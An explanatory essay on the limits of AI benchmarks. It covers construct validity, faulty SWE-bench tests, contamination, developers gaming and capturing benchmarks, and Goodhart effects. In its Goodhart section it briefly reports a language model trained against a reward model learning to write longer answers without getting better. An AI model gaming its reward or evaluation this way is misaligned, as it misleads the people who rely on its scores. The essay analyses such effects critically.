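# AI benchmarks as narrow measures: what scores leave out, how developers game and capture them, and what reform can do

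## What is an AI benchmark, and who relies on its scores?

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring them, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, photographs to label or recordings to transcribe. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at roughly college level. A system's result is usually one number, and a leaderboard publicly ranks systems by it. Critics hold that the number is a narrow measure, and that companies with a lot at stake have found ways to raise it or to influence which tests count. Most of them still want some form of measurement, because without it buyers and regulators have only the developer's word.

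Later writers mostly use the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021). It defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric (the scoring rule), which users treat as representing some task or ability and a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Most of the trouble starts with the step from dataset to ability, because labeling a set of questions "reasoning" does not make it a test of reasoning. The degree to which a test measures what it is claimed to measure is called construct validity. In practice, a benchmark need not be shared by a community, since many companies also use the word for private tests they write for their own products.

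### From a question to a rank

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, including this one: "One pump fills a tank in six hours, and another fills it in three. How long do they take together?" The options are (A) 2 hours, (B) 3 hours, (C) 4.5 hours and (D) 9 hours. The benchmark's file contains the question, the options and the correct answer, A.

A model never meets the file directly. A harness, meaning the software and settings with which someone runs and scores a model, turns the question into a prompt. It may add an instruction to reply with a single letter, or a few solved examples, and it fixes such things as how long the reply may be. The model returns some text, perhaps a line of working followed by "A". The harness picks out the letter, compares it with the key and records a mark of 1. A wrong letter gets 0. After all 200 questions the harness takes the average:

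score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₂₀₀) / 200

where each m is the mark on one question. With 164 right answers the model scores 82.0%. If a rival has 163, it scores 81.5% and stands one place lower on the leaderboard.

Suppose that for six of the 164 questions it answered correctly, the model wrote out the correct option, "2 hours", without giving its letter. A lenient harness accepts these answers, but a strict one marks them wrong, which lowers the same model's score to 79.0% and puts the rival, whose replies all had letters, ahead. The original half-point lead was also small. If the 200 questions are a random draw from some larger pool, the standard error on a score of 82% is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, but the leaderboard still ranks one model first and the other second.

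A benchmark score means little unless the questions are new to the model. Developers build a model by adjusting it on training data, then measure it on a separate test set. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as a competition in which model builders may do anything with the training set and are ranked on the test set. Statisticians would have kept the test set secret, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. This mattered less when each model learned from a fixed dataset. Developers now train on huge crawls of the web, so an outsider can no longer tell which questions a model has already seen. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called contamination. The usual precaution against it is a held-out test set, whose items the organisers keep from developers.

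### Who uses the scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarking to computer hardware, where buyers faced a growing range of machines and wanted a common way to compare them. Government buyers relied on standard tests because they had a duty to compare vendors fairly, while private firms could use cheaper alternatives. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, paid for a shared evaluation of speech-to-text systems, and IBM worked on what became the Common Task Framework, in which many teams attack one well-defined task. Researchers who had waited for infrequent evaluations could now test a change and keep it if the score rose. By the 1980s, then, people used benchmarks both to choose products and to guide research.

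The circle of users has widened a good deal since. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, draw on a list by Bordes and colleagues (2025) that sorts evaluation by the decision it feeds, and add journalists to it. With investors, whom Hardt's essay brings in, the main groups are these:

- Developers use scores during development to find errors and to choose between designs, and again at launch as advertising.
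- Researchers use them to show that a new method improves on an old one.
- Buyers use them to pick a model for a particular job.
- Investors hear them from chief executives, who, as Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes, recite their company's MMLU number in presentations to shareholders. He was writing shortly after news of an underdog's results on reasoning benchmarks had shaken world stock markets.
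- Journalists use them to report how far AI has come. Branford and Kraft's example is a *Forbes* article of March 2023 about OpenAI's GPT-4 outscoring 90% of the people trying to pass the bar exam.
- Operators and regulators want to know whether a system is ready for use and how likely it is to make serious errors. Branford and Kraft read the European Union's AI Act as requiring benchmarks of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

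These people need different things from a score. A developer comparing this week's version with last week's needs only the difference between two scores. A hospital needs to know whether the model is good enough to use on patients, and a lead over another model is little help in deciding that.

Hardy and colleagues found this split when they interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024: eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. Everyone used benchmarks for relative comparison, and researchers often used them for nothing else. One researcher said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published, and another said the goal in academia is to push the number higher. People in product and policy wanted an absolute judgement and mostly thought public benchmarks could not supply one. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful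 for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people. Several interviewees had written their own tests for the use they had in mind. One company had given up on automated scoring and read the outputs by hand.

The interviewees also gave more weight to bad scores than to good ones. A team might look for a bug after a drop in score, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score, however, did not get a model released. One software developer in the same study had a different experience, and had never seen anyone launch, or decline to launch, because of a benchmark. Nineteen interviews are too few to show which experience is more common.

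This study has other limits. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and referrals, and 16 of the 19 interviewees were men. The sample included one venture capitalist and no journalists. The study therefore shows that people who work closely with benchmarks discount them, but not whether people who see a score in a headline or a pitch do the same. I would guess they discount it less, because they have less to check it against. The findings also date from 2024 and concern that year's models and tests. Branford and Kraft, writing two years later, see no sign that wider awareness of the flaws has made benchmarks less important, and attribute this partly to the lack of a better alternative. They make a philosophical argument about the culture of the field, which is weaker evidence of what users do than interviews would be.

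### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings come up in almost every discussion of benchmarks, and neither started out in computing.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes Britain's experience with the new approach it adopted in 1971 as troublesome. By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. Some of this was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse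 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observations and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about examination results in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Hoskin (1996), who had already written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad one. This is a much stronger claim than Goodhart's, which was that observed correlations tend to break down when they are used for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, remark that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Here it means only that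 a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by moving it, to a degree that has to be established by evidence.

Campbell's law arguably predates Goodhart's, since the social scientist Donald Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in 1974. In the published text, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he warned that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes beyond Goodhart's law because the activity being measured gets worse along with the indicator. In *What Is Campbell's Law?* (2012), Ravitch, a critic of high-stakes school testing, uses the law to explain cheating and the narrowing of the curriculum. In AI, the corresponding worry would be that research shifts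 towards whatever the popular tests happen to contain.

Campbell did not oppose measurement, though opponents of testing like to cite him. He allowed that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank that opposes Ravitch in the school-testing debate, reads him as holding that measurement is essential and that its users must take concrete steps to protect it from distortion. That reading fits his project of evaluating social programmes, which required good indicators.

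### Reduction, gaming and capture

Complaints about benchmarks tend to run three claims together. They are separate, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Reduction is the claim that a score leaves things out, which can happen even when nobody cheats. A doctoral student working on medical AI, interviewed by Hardy and colleagues, found that models' results on multiple-choice medical questions did not reflect how they performed in clinical settings.

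Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. When the government set English hospitals a four-hour target for emergency patients, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could see them in time, and relabelled trolleys in hallways as beds, as ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts. Some hospitals also brought in extra staff for the weeks of measurement. This is harder to classify as gaming, because emergency patients presumably did get faster care in those weeks, but the results misleadingly suggested that care was as fast for the rest of the year. An example from AI is Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later said that its results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

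The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it, for instance when licensing rules keep competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They say regulation is captured when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it should.

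Most benchmarks have no regulator behind them, so the idea of capture needs adapting. A benchmark is captured when those being judged control what it measures, how it measures or what follows from the result. This definition drops the requirement of intent, which outsiders can seldom establish. The distinction between strong and weak capture remains useful, because a test that favours its sponsors may still be better than no test. In his later account, Goodhart also noted that an authority that has set a target wants to claim success, and so may ignore the people under it manipulating the result.

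The usual example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for its creation, that the two organisations kept this quiet until the release of OpenAI's o3 model, and that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. They consider this arrangement enough to undermine trustworthy evaluation. It is good evidence that OpenAI had a privileged position as a developer being tested, but the funding does not show that OpenAI used that position to raise o3's score.

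Reduction, gaming and capture can each occur without the others. The standard metric in speech recognition counts wrongly transcribed words, which is close to what users care about, and Hardy and colleagues' interviewees in that field were fairly content with it. That metric involves very little reduction, but a developer could still game it by training on the test recordings. A developer might also pay for a test of exactly the skills its model has and then score well on it honestly, which would be capture without gaming. Hiding the test items would help with the gaming but not with the capture.

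## What is lost when an ability is reduced to a score?

An ability becomes a score in stages, and something can drop out at each of them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the stages with a scheme they adapted from Robert Adcock and David Collier, who wrote for political scientists. Social scientists have to put numbers on things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues argue that anyone who measures "reasoning" or "stereotyping" in an AI system has the same problem. The scheme has four levels:

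- The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which also specifies what an observer would see if the thing were present.
- The *measuring instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, such as test items, instructions to human raters and rules for adding up.
- The *measurement* is the number that comes out.

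Their main example is measuring text that demeans social groups. A team would pick the groups and a definition, list the language patterns that qualify (such as comparing people to animals), train raters to spot them and add up the counts. Construct validity can fail in the definition or in the code. The list could leave out slurs, which anyone who knows the subject could point out. A bug could also drop one pattern from the total, which only someone able to read the code would notice.

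The scheme also fits software engineering, which Wallach and colleagues do not discuss. The background concept is the whole job of a software engineer. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard coding benchmark, narrows that job to fixing reported issues. Its instrument is a set of hidden unit tests, which are short programs that run code and check the result. Its measurement is the percentage of 500 issues for which the model's fix passes those tests.

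### Defining the ability

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench task comes from a reported issue that a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Many tasks in the original 2023 benchmark were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 tasks each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as the "Verified" set.

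The tasks leave out much of a software engineer's job. Somebody else has already noticed the problem, decided that it matters and written it up. The model does not have to find out what users want, design anything large or review a colleague's work. The fixes are also small. In a sample examined by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, the human-written fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. Fixing small reported faults is useful and worth measuring, but people are mistaken when they read the percentage as a measure of software engineering as a whole.

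Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often start testing for a concept without first defining it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define stereotypes only in general terms. Their developers relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. MATH's developers had "problem-solving abilities" in mind and FrontierMath's had AI's possible contributions to mathematical research, yet people cite both benchmarks as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

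For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Developers had defined what they wanted to measure in 78.2% of cases, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested; "harmlessness" is a typical example. So about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition and another 22% had none. The total of 59% is consistent with Branford and Kraft's summary of the review, "more than half". Elsewhere the paper applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which would bring the total to about 70%.

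A contested definition is a smaller problem than a missing one, because readers can at least see which meaning the developers chose. A lack of evidence is also more worrying than a contested definition, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it should. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many borrowed their questions from elsewhere, which can unintentionally narrow a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result does not predict how a model will handle large ones.

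The review has weaknesses. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and the two reviewers who read each of 46 papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model did the first round of screening. The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and it gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones. The review is decent evidence about academic practice up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the few scores that appear in launch announcements.

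### Turning the definition into a test

A patch (a proposed code change) counts as correct on SWE-bench Verified only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular change, so they had no reason to make sure that every other correct solution would pass.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another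 name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue did not describe. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks audited, which were chosen because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. The 82 tasks behind the figure make up 16% of the full 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The audit did not check the other 362 tasks, where overly lenient tests are more likely to be found. If the 82 tasks were truly impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer would score about 84%. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so part of the apparent slowdown in AI coding probably came from the test.

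Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also prompted models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks, which points to contamination. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It had a competitive interest in doing so, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, as METR notes. But OpenAI had also created the Verified set, and it published individual faulty tasks that anyone can inspect.

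OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

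Meanwhile, frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on those public tasks in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so if 200 to 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 to 105 of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes, which was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Broken tasks therefore raise the score in some cases and lower it in others, and nobody can tell from the total whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

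Benchmarks outside coding also contain faulty questions and grading. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong lists ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and graders that reject "4.00" when the key has "4". Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says up to one in twenty questions in the benchmarks he and Sanmi Koyejo examined are invalid.

### Would anyone use the code?

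Even a fair unit test checks only whether the code works. The people who maintain a project have to work with the code later, so they also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the twelve SWE-bench Verified projects and gave them 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, and why. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

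Maintainers disagree with one another, and the same maintainer may decide differently on another day. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 issues out of 100, and the maintainers would merge 27 of those patches. The raw merge rate of 27% is adjusted to 40%, and the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 33 points to 20.

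Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for noise. The gap between the share that passed and the share that would have been merged averaged 24 percentage points after this adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7, and 35 points without it. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue at all. The tests also missed some progress, because the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests do not check.

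METR cautions that its result does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Better prompting might have closed much of the gap. The maintainers worked on old issues and without their usual automated checks, although METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR also found that merge rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than scores, but this result mostly disappears when the sample includes only models that were the best of their time.

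In one of METR's checks, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in most of the tasks it examined. These results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted patches that were good enough to merge but had failed. A weak model's patch may fail an unfair test and also be wrong. With only 27 issues, METR's check is too small to show how often a model loses a mark because of an unfair test.

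### Averaging the results

The last stage is combining the results into one score. *Benchmarking Culture*, an essay by a machine learning researcher, suggests why evaluations keep ending in an average. People make an evaluation quantitative so that it is legible and fair to everyone, and they make it cover many situations by testing the system in all of them and reporting the mean.

A mean can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Take an invented safety test with 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in English and 100 in Bengali, where the score is the share of safe replies:

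| | Safe replies in English (of 900) | Safe replies in Bengali (of 100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 873 (97%) | 60 (60%) | 93.3% |
| Model B | 837 (93%) | 90 (90%) | 92.7% |

Model A ranks first, although it gives unsafe replies to four in ten Bengali requests. The ranking depends on the nine-to-one mix of languages that the test designer chose. With equal numbers of requests in each language, model A would score 78.5% and model B 91.5%.

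Developers write nearly all such safety tests in English, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, and attacks that fail in English can succeed in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages? (2026)* tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages. Its statistical model splits the result into the robustness of the system, the difficulty of the request, the general effect of the language and an extra gap for a particular request in a particular language. Bad translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this extra gap, although the analysis did expose some severe mistranslations.

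An average mixes different abilities as well as different groups of people. In Bean and colleagues' review, 61.2% of the benchmarks measured something that their developers had defined as having several parts. An "agent" test, for example, may need a model to understand a request, plan and produce output in a strict format. Two models with the same score may be failing at different parts, and a buyer who needs only one part cannot tell from the score which model to choose.

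A score also leaves out how serious each mistake is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. GraphCast, a machine learning model, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. Its longer-range forecasts tend to be blurry, because smoothing keeps the average error down when the future is uncertain. The usual scores also penalise a model too lightly for missing a rare storm. An energy company or a flood service might reasonably prefer a model with a worse average score if it predicted such storms better.

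Most benchmark papers do not report how precise the average is. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the rest, readers have no direct way to tell whether a lead, such as the half-point lead in the earlier 200-question example, is real or due to luck in the choice of questions.

### Do tests with the same label agree?

The faults described so far can be found by examining one benchmark at a time. Psychologists also compare tests with each other. Two tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should give less similar ones (discriminant validity).

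Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two benchmarks' rankings of the models matched, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

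A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the rankings give little sign that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. In contrast, two safety benchmarks that both tested bias, or both tested refusal, often ranked the models quite differently, with correlations near zero or negative. The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Whether two benchmarks used the same scoring format (such as multiple choice or a second language model as judge) predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they tested the same concept. The gender-bias and race-bias questions within one benchmark also agreed with each other better than the gender-bias questions from two different benchmarks did.

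BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, may measure careful reading rather than bias. One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the text gives no information about either person's strength. A model that picks John may be following a stereotype. But Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, points out in TecnoAndroid's account that a prejudiced model will pass if it recognizes the trick, while an unprejudiced model that misses it will fail and look biased.

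The data fit his argument. BBQ's accuracy score matched the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it matched the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a commercial model.

These results support only cautious conclusions. Two different things can rise together because both depend on a third, as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age among schoolchildren. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most tasks, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Knowledge and reasoning may therefore be separate abilities that current training happens to raise together. The BBQ result is also uncertain, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that BBQ could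 easily look closer to something else. This test also left out BBQ's separate bias score. The argument from the wording of the questions is at least as strong as the argument from the 0.15 figure.

Weak agreement among safety tests does not prove that they were badly built. "Bias" may cover several things that have no reason to vary together, in which case the mistake is to expect one number for it. In the study, tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, as the developers of the over-refusal tests intended. Tests can detect the difference between two concepts when people define one by contrast with the other and build a test for that difference.

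### The score or the claim?

A defender of benchmarks can accept almost all of this and reply that every measurement leaves things out. A thermometer isn't broken because it doesn't measure wind or humidity. Someone who reads 18 degrees and wears a T-shirt in a gale has drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading.

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this reply into a theory. In their view, which comes from educational testing, validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from a score and not to the score itself. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. A careful user first specifies the inference, then works out which assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and finally cuts the inference back to what the evidence supports. A bolder inference needs more assumptions. The 80.9%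 on SWE-bench Verified could support at least these:

- *The model would pass about 81% of new tasks collected in the same way.* This requires that the model had not seen the test tasks, that they are a fair sample and that there are enough of them. With 500 tasks the standard error is under two points, so the number is large enough. The first assumption fails, given the signs of contamination.
- *The model fixes about 81% of such issues to the satisfaction of the people who run the project.* This also requires that the tests and the maintainers agree. METR found that they often do not.
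- *The model can do 81% of a software engineer's work.* This would require that small reported issues in 12 Python projects represent the whole job, which is implausible on its face.

Put this way, METR's study and the benchmark do not conflict. METR argues that people should treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not that benchmarks carry no signal. A narrower claim can also still be useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that error rates on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, do not carry over to other sets of images, while the ranking of models mostly does. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give policymakers a shorter version of the procedure, which is to find out what someone is claiming and what they tested, then check whether the two match. They use GPQA, a respected science test, to show how people draw inflated claims about reasoning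 from a sound benchmark.

The reply is mostly right about reduction but works less well for faulty benchmarks, because the person who draws a conclusion from a score usually cannot check the assumptions behind it. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to find out how many of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks were unfair, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro for months before finding that nearly a third of that benchmark's public tasks were broken. A hospital or a journalist could not do this kind of checking. Developers also make a claim when they name a benchmark. Calling it a "bias benchmark" tells readers what the score means, so it seems unfair to put all the blame on readers who believe it.

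## Why does rewarding a measure make it less informative?

The assumptions that connect a score to an ability can hold when a benchmark is new and fail a year later, even if the questions have not changed. In the meantime, developers have learned that a higher score brings customers and investors. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will then become less reliable but does not explain why. Manheim and Garrabrant give four reasons. They imagine someone who has a goal, such as buying a capable model, but cannot observe it directly and relies on a measure instead. A Goodhart effect occurs when pursuing the measure breaks its statistical connection with the goal.

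### Four ways the connection breaks

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because every score reflects both ability and other factors, such as lucky guesses, so the model with the highest score also tends to have been lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing a basketball team on height alone. Even if all the developers in a table of thirty models were honest, a buyer who takes the top model should expect it to do somewhat worse in use than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since the top scorer is still likely to be better than average.

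*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the measure reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in a storm. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar limit at about 84%, because of the faulty tasks OpenAI found. Below that level, a higher score is a reasonable sign of better programming, but above it, extra points can come only from guessing or remembering details that the tasks never mentioned.

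*Causal* Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the measure, or on something that feeds into it, and the action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests with similar results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, one of the reasons for the agreement goes away, and each test then predicts the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training, where developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length. A language model trained to raise that rating then writes longer answers that are no better. A benchmark whose grader favours long answers has the same weakness.

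*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A developer does much the same when it trains its model on leaked test questions to win customers. It can also exploit the other mechanisms, such as by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the luckiest result.

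The same act can be causal or adversarial depending on who relies on the score. Drilling a model on a test's format is causal if the team then misjudges its own progress, and adversarial if the team does it to impress buyers. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* against diagnosing any of the four forms from symptoms alone. A score that no longer predicts performance looks the same whether luck, a ceiling or cheating is responsible, but each calls for a different remedy. Replacing leaked questions, for example, does not fix a ceiling.

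Pushing a measure too far can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one holds depends on the likelihood of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Ordinary luck moves a benchmark score by a few points, but a leaked answer key could take a weak model close to 100%. If such keys are available, a search for the highest score will tend to find the models that have one.

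### How far a lead shrinks

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

score = ability + gaming

where "gaming" stands for all the points that do not come from ability, including luck. Take a large group of models and choose units so that the variance of ability across the group, a measure of how widely the models differ, is 1. Call the variance of gaming g. Assume for now that gaming is unrelated to ability and that both follow a bell curve. The variance of the scores is then 1 + g, of which ability contributes 1, and when one model leads another by 10 points:

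expected lead in ability = 10 / (1 + g)

The expected lead in ability is 8 points at g = 0.25, 5 points at g = 1 (where gaming varies as much as ability does), and 2 points at g = 4.

This formula counts only the differences in gaming between developers, not the overall amount. If every developer gained exactly six points by gaming, g would be zero and a 10-point lead would be real, although every score would be six points too high. A buyer who only wanted the best available model would still choose correctly, but a hospital that required 90% accuracy could end up with a model that achieved 84%.

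Rewards make the measure less informative by raising g. When little is at stake, g is mostly luck. Once a high score is worth money, some companies put a lot of work into gaming and others very little, so the differences grow. The model in front is still more likely than not to be the better one, however large g becomes, so the ranking still carries some information.

That reassurance depends on gaming being unrelated to ability, but a developer with a weak model may have more reason to game. If c is the covariance of gaming and ability, which is negative when weaker developers game more, the fraction 1/(1 + g) becomes (1 + c)/(1 + g + 2c). With g = 4 and c = −1.5 the result is −0.25, so a model that scores 10 points higher is on average 2.5 points lower in ability. This reversal happens only when c is below −1, which requires gaming to vary more than ability.

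*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes!" Here, that means shrinking each lead by the right fraction. But the fraction depends on g, which nobody can work out from the scores on a single test. Estimating g requires a second measure that nobody has much reason to game.

### When effort moves to what the test measures

A reward can also do harm when developers earn every point honestly, because it may draw effort away from work that the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed this idea in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where the employer has a good measure of output. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. Their example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected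 teachers to work harder, and opponents expected them to drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. The employer sees imperfect signals of some of the efforts and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen. A developer puts effort e₁ into skills that a benchmark tests and effort e₂ into things it does not test, such as reliability in long conversations. The cost of this work is

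cost = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + e₁e₂/2

The last term makes each sort of work more expensive as the developer does more of the other, because engineers and computing time are limited. Satisfied customers bring in a base reward of 1 per unit of either effort. Investors who follow the leaderboard add a bonus of b per unit of e₁. The developer raises each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

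1 + b = e₁ + e₂/2 and 1 = e₂ + e₁/2

The solution is e₁ = (2 + 4b)/3 and e₂ = (2 − 2b)/3. Suppose that users value a unit of the untested work three times as much as a unit of the tested work:

| Bonus b | Tested effort e₁ | Untested effort e₂ | Value to users (e₁ + 3e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With the full bonus, the developer does more work in total and the measure triples, yet users get a quarter less. The benchmark still measures e₁ correctly, but it has become a poor indicator of everything else. A customer who once took a good score as a sign of a carefully made product would now be wrong to do so.

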